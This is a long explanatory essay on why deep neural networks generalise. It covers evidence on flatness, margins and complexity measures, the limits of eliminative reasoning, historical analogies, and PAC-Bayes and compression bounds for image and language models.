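$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}-\text{pairs ranked wrongly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

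A pair counts as correct if the sharper network has the higher test error. A score of 1 means sharpness orders all the networks correctly, and −1 means it reverses the order. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates closely with test error. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too, which would make flatness sufficient but not necessary for good generalisation.

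Neither held up. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between flatness and generalisation was close to zero or negative. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, flatter networks did consistently worse on altered kinds of images.

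Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and considered only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated well with test error. When they pooled the groups, the correlations they highlight were only 0.30 and −0.36.

The learning rate may explain some of these patterns. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates correlated with flatter minima. High learning rates can help a ResNet trained from scratch, but they can harm a fine-tuned model by destroying useful features it already has. Flatness could therefore correlate with good generalisation in training from scratch and with bad generalisation in fine-tuning, without causing either.

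The right measure also depends on the data. In a simple linear model, they showed that one version of average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is a good guide when only a few inputs matter. The corresponding worst-case version equals the largest absolute coefficient, which is a good guide when the target depends on many inputs about equally.

Newer theoretical results are also mixed. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that the flattest perfect fits to the training data generalise when the target is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction in the input. But flatness isn't sufficient for every architecture. When the task is to tell whether two particular input bits differ, all the flattest two-layer ReLU networks generalise if their hidden units have no bias (an adjustable constant added to the weighted sum). If the units have biases,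 at least one of the flattest networks is wrong on every unseen input.

Other recent work uses grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) argues that generalisation requires flatness but not neural collapse. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) instead reported that networks can generalise without flatness. Training that explicitly reduces sharpness did not reliably cause generalisation, but it made the transition much faster. This is evidence that flatness is relevant to generalisation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

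### Norms, margins and other complexity measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared many proposed measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained a large set of networks with varied settings on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, then used Kendall's correlation to score how well each measure ranked the networks. Flatness measures looked the most promising. According to the essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, many measures taken from generalisation bounds ranked networks the wrong way round, with smaller bounds tending to go with larger generalisation gaps.

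Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), objected that this kind of scoring can hide failures. Suppose a measure scores 0.8 in nine settings and −1 in a tenth. It averages 0.62 even though it gets every comparison in the tenth setting wrong. Such an average may be good enough for choosing between networks, but a measure that explains generalisation shouldn't rank networks backwards when the batch size or depth changes. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore proposed judging measures by their robustness across settings. By that standard, norm-based bounds clearly fail in Nagarajan and Kolter's batch-size experiment.

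Conclusions about margins can depend heavily on how researchers correct for the scale of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided the margins by a product of the layers' norms and found that, among random fits with similar normalised loss, wider networks generalised better. Peleg and Hein made the same comparison but divided by an estimate of how fast the scores change with the input, and found that narrower networks generalised better.

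The results also suggest that margins are relevant. As networks became wider, SGD produced larger margins and higher test accuracy, whereas random fits improved little on either measure. But width and margin changed together, so the experiment doesn't show that the larger margins caused the higher accuracy.

According to the essay, nobody has identified a quantity that causes generalisation, and the candidates "all break under some experimental condition." Small norms have an advantage over flatness in one recent construction. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* describes a two-layer ReLU model in which a memorising solution and a generalising one have exactly the same Hessian trace, a measure of flatness. The generalising solution has the smaller norm because it reuses shared structure, but only once the training set is large enough.

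## How much a negative result tells us

Researchers have ruled out many explanations of generalisation without finding one that works in every setting. It is tempting to treat this as progress by elimination:

1. Explanations of type T fail.
2. The only other explanations are of type U.
3. Therefore, the correct explanation is of type U.

For example, T might stand for explanations based on the training algorithm, and U for explanations based on the structure of the data.

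The argument also assumes that a correct explanation exists. In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, the philosopher of science James Woodward (2024) discusses this kind of reasoning as "inference to the only explanation". Scientists assume that something explains a phenomenon, list the candidates, and look for evidence against all but one. Woodward calls the initial assumption crucial and warns that it may be mistaken. It would be mistaken here if networks generalised for different reasons in different cases, with no general explanation to find.

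The numbered premises are hard to establish too. An experiment usually refutes particular explanations of a given type, such as those based on one measure of flatness, rather than the whole type. Premise 2 requires a complete list of types that don't overlap. But an explanation may depend on how a training algorithm interacts with a certain kind of data, and evidence against explanations based on the algorithm alone doesn't count against it.

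### Where the probability goes

Suppose that there are ten named explanations, each with a probability of 5%, and that the other 50% belongs to explanations nobody has thought of. Exactly one explanation is correct. If an experiment refutes explanation $i$ and has no other bearing on the matter, the probability of any other explanation $j$ becomes

$$P(H_j\mid H_i\text{ is false})=\frac{P(H_j)}{1-P(H_i)}$$

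Each surviving explanation rises from 5% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The unnamed remainder rises from 50% to about 52.6%, so it gains more than all nine survivors together. The same happens with each further refutation.

| Named explanations refuted | Each survivor | Unnamed remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 10 | none left | 100% |

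Even the last named explanation has only a 9% chance of being right. If there are only two possible explanations, however, refuting one raises the other's probability to 100%, no matter how improbable it was before.

Philosophers call the remainder the catch-all hypothesis. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2015) points out that, without evidence against the catch-all, elimination can never raise a named explanation above

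$$\frac{P(H_j)}{P(H_j)+P(H_{\text{catch-all}})}$$

If the catch-all starts out as probable as the best named explanation, this limit is one half. Successful predictions by a surviving explanation don't easily get around the limit, because nobody can calculate how probable a result would be under an explanation that nobody has formulated. It is therefore unclear how far the result favours the surviving explanation over the catch-all.

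The 50% in the example is an assumption. If the unknown explanations had a combined probability of 1% and the ten named ones had 9.9% each, refuting nine would raise the tenth to about 91%. The value of elimination therefore depends mostly on how much probability we should assign to the unknown explanations.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

John Stuart Mill thought that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for the known facts, and that there are probably a thousand others that human minds are unfitted to conceive, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. The physicist Pierre Duhem made a similar point by contrasting physics with geometry, where if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. An experiment that refutes the theory that light consists of projectiles doesn't prove that light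 is a wave, because light might be something else. Quantum theory later replaced both pictures with one in which light has some features of each.

In 2006, Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, used the history of science to support this worry. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then modern mechanics. Stanford argues that the available evidence at each stage also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that scientists today are probably overlooking well-supported alternatives too, though he concedes that the historical record is fallible evidence for this.

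*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that the record shows only that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that alternatives exist in any particular case. Responding to a related worry about rivals that would fit all possible evidence, Philip Kitcher asked sceptics to produce a rival explanation before expecting anyone to lose confidence in the current one.

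Kitcher's reply is reasonable for a theory with a long record of success, such as the theory that genes consist of DNA. It gives little support to theories of generalisation, because none of them has such a record.

Evidence can also suggest that the remainder is small. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* proposes several signs of this, including a theory's long-term stability despite vigorous attempts to find alternatives. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, argues that a broader conception of evidence can justify elimination where narrower ones fail. The remainder for deep learning should be large by the standard of stability, because the leading explanations have changed several times since 2014 and theorists are still proposing new ones.

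### Does the failure of theory point to the data?

In his April 2026 *Quick Paper Review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan was more convinced by Simon and colleagues' argument that some scientific theory of deep learning will emerge than by their argument that it will be broad or useful. The main application he could find was a method for adjusting training settings as networks grow, which he noted engineers could also derive from experiments or simple models.

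A commenter instead argued that deep learning theory is fairly impressive, so its difficulty in connecting with the most advanced language models is major evidence that researchers need a theory of data. If the theory were worse, the same difficulty would leave more doubt about whether the relevant complexity lay in the data or in the learning process.

This is a sound principle, since a failed search is better evidence of absence when the search was thorough. Suppose that the missing explanation is equally likely to lie mainly in the learning process or mainly in the data. Suppose also that theorists who study the learning process would have succeeded by now with probability 60% if it lay there, and 10% if it lay in the data. Their failure then raises the probability that it lies in the data from 50% to

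$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.4}\approx 69\%$$

If their methods were so weak that the 60% should be 15%, the same failure raises it only to 51%.

The commenter also gave a reason to expect a division of labour. In physics, many materials behave like a gas regardless of their details, but fracture strength can depend closely on the particular sample. A good theory of learning could likewise identify which behaviours are generic and which depend on the data. The commenter acknowledged that the theory of data can't yet explain the behaviours that depend on it. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but researchers have no principled way to predict this from the three tasks' loss functions.

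Chan replied that deep learning theory already used sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and that this mathematics was even less suitable than today's. By this argument, sophistication is a poor reason to think that the theory would have succeeded if the answer lay in the learning process, so the 60% in the calculation is too high. He added that simple models of how networks pack many features into few units have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory uses techniques derived from them.

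He also asked why anyone should expect an adequate explanation to exist, whether in the data or in the learning process. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the explanation lies in the learning process, a 40% chance that it lies in the data, and a 20% chance that no adequate explanation exists, in which case theorists were certain to fail. With the original success rates of 60% for the learning process and 10% for the data, their failure raises the probability that the explanation lies in the data to 50% and the probability that none exists to 28%. The probability that it lies in the learning process falls to 22%.

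The commenter also argued from the no-free-lunch theorems that, if no method generalises on all possible data, a language model's ability to generalise must reflect structure that its training data share with new tasks. Chan answered that the theorems also imply that the learner matters, since a rock can't generalise however much data it is given.

Chan seems to be right that the failure of current theory is weak evidence about where the explanation lies. The commenter is right that researchers need a theory of data, but the no-free-lunch theorems establish this regardless of how well theories of learning have done. Simon and colleagues had already made much the same point, replying to critics who want a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning that both are necessary.

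Experiments that change the learner and keep the data fixed tell us more than a record of failure does. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical images when they started from the same random noise. This suggests that many details of the architecture matter little for that task. Simon and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the architectures share an inductive bias. They may be right, so the result doesn't show that the data explain everything.

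Three days after the review, Chan partly withdrew his criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Conversations with colleagues and further reading had convinced him that research on very wide networks had made cumulative progress, including predictions that held up in practice. He still considered the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older bounds, and he thought a full explanation of generalisation was far from established. The commenter also started from the failure of theory, but how badly theory has failed evidently depends on which work one counts.

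### *Perceptrons* and the age of the Sun

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) contains the best-known negative result about neural networks. A perceptron was an early network in which fixed detectors each examined some of the inputs and a single threshold unit added up their outputs. Training adjusted only the weights of that unit. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't compute whether an odd number of its $n$ inputs are on (their parity) unless at least one detector examines all $n$.

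In the proof, each detector depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ inputs. Rearranging the inputs doesn't change their parity, so the weighted sum must stay on the same side of the threshold for every rearrangement, and so must its average over all of them. This average is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $m$, the number of inputs that are on. As $m$ goes from 0 to $n$, the correct answer changes at every step, so the polynomial must cross the threshold $n$ times. A polynomial of degree $k$ can cross it at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

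The theorem doesn't apply to networks with several adjustable layers. With two inputs, for instance, one hidden unit can fire when at least one input is on and another when both are on. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first's gives the parity. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", but this was an intuition they hadn't proved.

Many readers nevertheless took the book to show that neural networks were a dead end and that AI should rely on symbolic programs. The theorem ruled out only a narrow class of networks, but they treated it as ruling out all of them. Competition for funding also helped cause neural network research to decline. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert later told the story as a fairy tale about two sisters. The "artificial" sister, who builds her models from computer programs, wants to keep the money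 of Lord DARPA, the US defence research agency, for herself. Minsky and Papert play the huntsman who tries to kill her "natural" sister.

In the 1980s, researchers trained networks with several layers by backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how the loss changes with each weight. These networks can learn to recognise photographs, even though the parity of many bits remains hard for them to learn.

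Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age failed for a different reason. Nobody knew the physics that would have corrected it. Kelvin calculated an age of about 20 million years, but biologists needed hundreds of millions of years or more for evolution. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan suggests that Kelvin's estimate is the closest parallel in physics to the random-label experiment.

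A rough modern version of the calculation shows why the figure was so low. If the Sun were a lump of coal, it would burn out within a few thousand years. Gravity is a better source, because a contracting Sun heats up as its matter falls inward. With the Sun's mass $M$ and radius $R$, and the gravitational constant $G$, the energy available is roughly

$$\frac{GM^2}{R}\approx 3.8\times10^{41}\text{ joules}$$

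The Sun gives off about $3.8\times10^{26}$ joules per second, so this energy would last about 30 million years. Someone choosing between the two sources would have rejected burning and accepted contraction. The actual source is nuclear fusion. Four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they form, and by Einstein's $E=mc^2$ the lost mass becomes energy. Even if only a tenth of the Sun's mass fuses, the energy would last about ten billion years.

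A physicist who trusted the biologists could have drawn a better conclusion from the same calculation. No known source could have powered the Sun for 300 million years, so an unknown source must have done so, supplying about ten times as much energy as contraction. This conclusion would have been correct and useful, although it gave no hint that the energy came from atomic nuclei.

Chan thinks it would also have been correct to conclude that more work on classical mechanics wouldn't reveal the Sun's age. Similarly, he thinks a theory that aims to explain much of deep learning should identify an insight that the older learning theory lacked, as relativity and quantum mechanics did for the Sun. Without one, he would be sceptical of the theory until it produced interesting experimental results.

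### When negative results are strong

A negative result can shrink the unnamed remainder if it excludes all explanations that share some property, including ones nobody has formulated. For example, the random-label argument applies to every bound that depends only on the model class, the algorithm and the number of examples, including bounds nobody has written down. Suppose such a result refutes one of the ten named explanations and half of the unnamed ones. The remainder then falls from 50% to about 36%, and each surviving named explanation rises from 5% to about 7%.

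Woodward gives an example from the study of gravity. The parameterised post-Newtonian formalism describes a wide range of possible theories by a small set of measurable numbers and principles. One of the principles is the equivalence principle, which implies that all bodies fall at the same rate in a gravitational field. Precise tests confirmed it and so ruled out, in one step, every theory that violates it. Repeating the procedure left general relativity as the only explanation consistent with the evidence, at least under the conditions that the formalism covers.

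Randomised experiments work similarly. If researchers assign a drug to patients at random, a hidden common cause is very unlikely to explain why the patients who receive it recover more often. The researchers therefore don't have to list the possible common causes.

According to Marshall (2021), in *Stanford*, a seminar handout on Kyle Stanford's 2006 book, Stanford replies that a systematic classification doesn't solve the problem because it assumes a background theory, which may itself have unconceived rivals. Smeenk (2026), in *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, adds that each set of tests identifies the best account only for a certain range of conditions, and that quite different fundamental theories may give similar results within that range. Tests under other conditions can distinguish those theories, but only if a candidate theory connects the two sets of conditions.

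Theorists of deep learning have no comparable classification. Their negative results come from separate settings, and there is no established theory of how far a result from one setting applies to another.

Excluding a broad class also tends to leave a vague alternative. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* illustrates this with the hypothesis that the Earth's rotation completely explains the Sun's apparent motion across the sky. That hypothesis and its denial cover every possibility, but the denial has no specific observable consequences because it could be true in so many ways. Similarly, the claim that a successful bound must depend on the trained network or its data is well supported, but it doesn't predict any network's test error.

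Negative results also depend on their premises, and some premises go unnoticed for years. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes a case from particle physics. In the 1960s, physicists hoped to unify the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. In 1967, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the only possible combination left the two independent of each other. This ended most work on the project. But the theorem also assumed, without stating it, that the symmetries form a standard mathematical structure called a Lie algebra. In the early 1970s, three groups used a more general structure and found a combination in which the two are not independent, now called supersymmetry. The groups had other aims, and none of their original papers mentioned the theorem.

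Negrea and colleagues similarly defended uniform convergence by applying it to a surrogate, which Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem doesn't cover.

In *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023) compare the premises of an impossibility theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one combination doesn't open the lock, and researchers can then try changing each premise. Their example is Arrow's theorem, which is about combining people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. It proves that no method of doing this satisfies a short list of fairness conditions if people may rank the options in any order.

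The US Forest Service faced this problem in the 1990s, when interested parties disagreed about which plan it should choose for land in a proposed oil and gas lease. But the legal process produced plans with a natural order. If everyone prefers plans closer to their own favourite, and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other plan in a majority vote. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that people can rank the plans in any order.

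Impossibility results can also save effort. In *what good are impossibility results*, uvdn7 quotes the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who wrote in 1989 that researchers can learn from such results when to stop trying to improve an algorithm. She added that most developers keep trying anyway, which may just mean that their goals are flexible.

The negative results on deep learning show much of what a successful theory must depend on. Such a theory needs a premise about the data, and any quantity it relies on must pass the random-label test. The table lists the main results, the premise each depends on, and the approaches that remain open.

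| Result | What it excludes | Key premise | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free lunch (Wolpert; Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David) | A method that does well on every possible labelling | Any labelling may be the true one, and most inputs are unseen | Assumptions about the data |
| Goel and colleagues | Efficient learning of every target that a small one-layer network can produce | The learner uses only averages, with squared loss and Gaussian inputs | Narrower sets of targets; methods that use individual examples |
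| Zhang and colleagues | Informative bounds based only on the model class, algorithm and number of examples | The network is large enough to fit random labels | Bounds that use the data or the trained network, such as margin and PAC-Bayes bounds |
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Two-sided uniform convergence as an explanation in their constructed problem | Noise dimensions far outnumber examples | One-sided bounds; surrogates; problems without this structure |
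| Bartlett and Long | Tight bounds for least-norm regression that use only the learned function, the number of examples and the failure probability | The bound must also hold when inputs repeat | Bounds that use the training inputs; assuming a continuous distribution |
| Gastpar and colleagues | Bounds that are tight for every algorithm and distribution | Examples number at most half the VC dimension | Bounds that state the algorithms or distributions for which they are tight |
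| Geiping and colleagues | SGD noise as a necessary cause | Results for CIFAR-10, with a penalty that replaces one effect of the noise | Noise as one of several ways to obtain the same effect |
| Dinh and colleagues | Flatness, as usually measured, as a necessary condition | Rescaling the weights can leave the function unchanged | Measures that ignore rescaling; claims about only the networks that training finds |
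| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Adaptive sharpness as a general guide to test error | The models and measures they tested are representative | Measures suited to a particular kind of data or training |

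## Bounds that give usable numbers: PAC-Bayes and compression

The random-label experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the trained network, and some of these give informative numbers for real networks. They change one step of the counting argument by allowing the failure probability $\delta$ to be divided unequally among the functions in the class. The counting argument divides it equally, so the bound for each function depends on the size of the whole class.

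Suppose a theorist gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing any data, and the weights add up to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a single function exceeds its training error by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. In the proof that Wilson gives, $t$ differs from function to function, so that this probability equals $P(h)\,\delta$. The probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function therefore satisfies

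$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

A function with a large weight gets a tight guarantee, however many other functions the class contains.

One way to choose the weights is to fix a code that describes each function as a string of bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. If someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, the tosses spell out a given description of $K$ bits with probability $2^{-K}$. They can't spell out two descriptions at once, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights. The result is the description-length bound:

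$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a network described in 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.26. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a description of about 1,400 bits, and above about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes) the bound is vacuous. For a million weights of 32 bits each, the bound is again 15.

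The theorist must fix the code in advance. Otherwise one could assign the trained network the one-bit description "0" and obtain a bound of 0.6 percentage points for any network. Wilson stresses that this is the only requirement. A badly chosen code makes the bound loose but not false. In practice, $K$ is the size of the compressed file that stores the network, plus a few bits to mark where it ends.

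The bound passes the random-label test. Describing a network that reproduces random CIFAR-10 labels almost certainly takes about as many bits as the labels themselves, roughly 166,000, so the bound for that network is vacuous.

### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

Recording exact weights wastes bits if slightly different weights would work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") remove this waste. They use two probability distributions over functions, a prior $P$ and a posterior $Q$. The theorist fixes $P$ before seeing the data and may choose $Q$ afterwards in any way. The bound applies to a randomised classifier, which draws a new function from $Q$ for each prediction.

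The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two are the same, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on functions that $P$ made improbable. In a simplified form of the theorem that Dziugaite and Roy use, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

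$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\mathrm{err}_S(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac n\delta}{2(n-1)}}$$

If $Q$ always picks the same function, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$ and the result is almost the description-length bound. The divergence can be much smaller if $Q$ is spread over many good functions. Suppose the prior is uniform over $2^{20}$ functions, so that naming one takes 20 bits. If $2^{15}$ of them do equally well and $Q$ picks among those at random, the divergence is only 5 bits, a saving of 15. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes this saving as getting bits back for not caring which good function one ends up with.

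The terms come from Bayesian statistics, but the theorem doesn't require the prior to be a sensible belief or the posterior to follow from Bayes' rule.

### Bounds for image networks

Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks to tell the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution centred on its trained value, and ran gradient descent again to adjust the centres and widths of the distributions so as to minimise the bound. Wider distributions can lower the KL divergence, but they add noise that raises the training error. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which don't depend on the data.

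For one network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 and the randomised network's training error was 2.8%. The simplified formula gives a bound of about 24%, and the sharper version that Dziugaite and Roy used gives 16.1%. With random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000, which made the bound vacuous.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) applied the compression methods that engineers use to fit networks onto phones. They removed two thirds of the weights of MobileNet, a small image network, and rounded the rest to a small set of values. The compressed file was 452 kilobytes. The network also tolerated some random noise in its weights, which reduced the size used in the PAC-Bayes calculation by another 102 kilobytes.

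Zhou and colleagues also proved that networks which overfit can't be compressed very far on average. If a network makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, its mistakes help reveal which images it was trained on, so it must store information about them. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, removing half the weights did little harm to training accuracy, whether the networks were trained on true or random labels. As they removed more, training accuracy fell faster for networks trained with a larger share of random labels.

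Lotfi and colleagues built compression into the training. They restricted the weights $w$ to a small random slice of the possible values:

$$w=w_0+Av$$

Here $w_0$ is the random starting point, $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and $v$ is a list of numbers much shorter than $w$. Training adjusts only $v$, so the description doesn't have to include anything else. Training also chooses a few values and rounds each entry of $v$ to one of them, and common values receive shorter codes. One MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, and its bound was 11.6%, compared with 46% for Zhou and colleagues' MNIST network.

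| Bound | Task | Guaranteed error | Measured test error | Network covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two categories | 16.1–22.3% | 3.2–3.5% (originals: 1.3–1.8%) | Retrained, with random noise in the weights |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 96.5% | About 40% before adding noise | Pruned and rounded, with noise in the weights |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 4.3% for an ordinary ResNet-18 | Trained in a random slice and rounded |

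All of these bounds are better than guessing, which would give errors of 50%, 99.9% and 90%. They are still far above the measured errors, and none of them applies to the original network. The ResNet-18 figure comes from the SGD run in Geiping and colleagues' experiment, so it is the error of an ordinarily trained network, not the compressed one. On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the bound only to 93.5%.

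Lotfi and colleagues also report a much tighter bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Wilson, a co-author, cites to show how tight these bounds can be. They trained a network on part of the data, built the prior around it, and calculated the bound using only the remaining data. This is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the remaining data. But the final network hardly differed from the one the prior was built around, so the bound amounted to testing a trained network on held-back images. They conclude that such a bound doesn't explain the learning that went into the prior. The 58.2% bound is therefore the relevant one for an explanation.

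Even a loose bound can be informative if it changes in the right direction. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. The convolutional network had the better bound on CIFAR-10 photographs, but the worse one after they shuffled the pixels. When they shuffled the labels instead, both bounds were 100%. For ResNet-18, the bound was 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% with full-batch training, which fits the evidence that noise in SGD isn't necessary for generalisation.

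In one comparison, the bounds were tighter for networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that their compression method was the cause, and that better methods might show that larger networks are more compressible.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended compression bounds to a model of the GPT-2 type, but the compressed model produced mostly strings of common words and punctuation, with almost no grammatical phrases.

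That bound counted each document as one training example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted each token instead, which makes $n$ much larger and allows a longer description. The tokens in a text depend on one another, so this needs a version of the theorem that doesn't assume independent examples. Rounding the weights of a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model then compressed it enough. The rounded model had better bounds than the earlier model and wrote visibly more coherent text.

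The best bounds for large language models now come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They measure a model's loss by how improbable it considered each token that actually came next. Their bound on the gap between expected and training loss, which they take from a 2025 paper by Finzi and others, is

$$C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt{C}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies, and $C$ is essentially the description length divided by the number of training tokens, in natural-logarithm units (nats).

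The 2025 paper rounded each weight to 4 bits. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given computing budget train on about 20 tokens per weight, so $C$ is $4\ln2/20$, or about 0.14, whatever the model's size. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the formula gives about 2.0 nats per token even without the part that depends on $\Sigma$. At 1 bit per weight, this falls to about 0.64. For comparison, a model that assigns every token the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats. The real gap should be close to zero when a model is trained on each token only once, so these guarantees are still loose.

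Qiu and colleagues reached about 1 bit per weight by describing how to train a model instead of listing its weights. At each step, a student model generates many random batches of text, a teacher model, which trains on real text, selects one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random-number generator can reproduce the batches, so the description only needs to record which batch the teacher selected each time. This takes few bits if the student and teacher already make similar predictions. The description length therefore depends on what the student learns from the teacher, and not directly on how many weights it has.

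By this measure, larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. This supports Lotfi and colleagues' suspicion about the earlier compression methods, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models also used more computation to decode the description. The bounds improved with model size and were better than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no harm. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, correctly predicting gradual overfitting.

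The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher, which is the model trained in the ordinary way. Qiu and colleagues calculate only the length of the description, which is enough for a bound but not for storing the model. Producing the description itself would take too long, because it requires finding the right batch at each step.

Other recent bounds cover only part of what a model has learned. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training that rewards a language model for answers that pass an automatic check. It compresses only the changes this training makes to the weights and takes the earlier model as given. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem to language models used as judges.

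If only the prompt changes, the description can be very short. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits, which limits the gap to about 0.33 with 1,000 examples. With 100 examples the bound is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this problem with more informative priors, which can give plausible prompts shorter descriptions than random strings of tokens.

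A bound for a compressed network can also be extended to the original, because the original's error is at most the compressed network's error plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree. That share can be estimated without labels. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar argument, adding the measured difference in loss between a language model and a simplified version of it. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) also derives bounds through surrogate models, and cites work by Khoat Than and Dat Phan on non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks. Theory can therefore bound the error of unmodified networks, although the best-known bounds apply only to altered ones.

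### Wilson's case that the theory already exists

Wilson claims that three puzzling behaviours of neural networks never required rethinking generalisation. Networks can fit noise and still generalise, they generalise with more weights than examples, and their test error can fall, rise and then fall again as they grow. He says that simple models behave in the same ways, and that theorems known for decades explain all three behaviours.

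One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx^j$, trained with the penalty

$$\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad\gamma>1$$

Because the penalty grows with the power $j$, the polynomial uses high powers only when the data require them. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. In tests on three problems, a penalised degree-15 polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of data. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias because it favours some functions without excluding the others. The description-length bound also gives some functions a small penalty and others a large one.

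He is right that a large model class doesn't prevent a guarantee, as the bounds for image networks and language models confirm. He doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists several features that he considers more distinctive, such as how networks learn useful representations of their inputs.

The main objection is still that the bound doesn't explain why training produced a compressible network. If training had produced an incompressible one, the theorem would hold but the bound would be vacuous. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that these bounds are tight only if functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues justify that assumption by pointing to the structure in real data.

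Wilson's best reply is a version of the volume hypothesis, and he cites the guess-and-check experiments to support it. If most weight settings that fit the data also generalise, training would be likely to end at a bad solution only if it favoured bad solutions.

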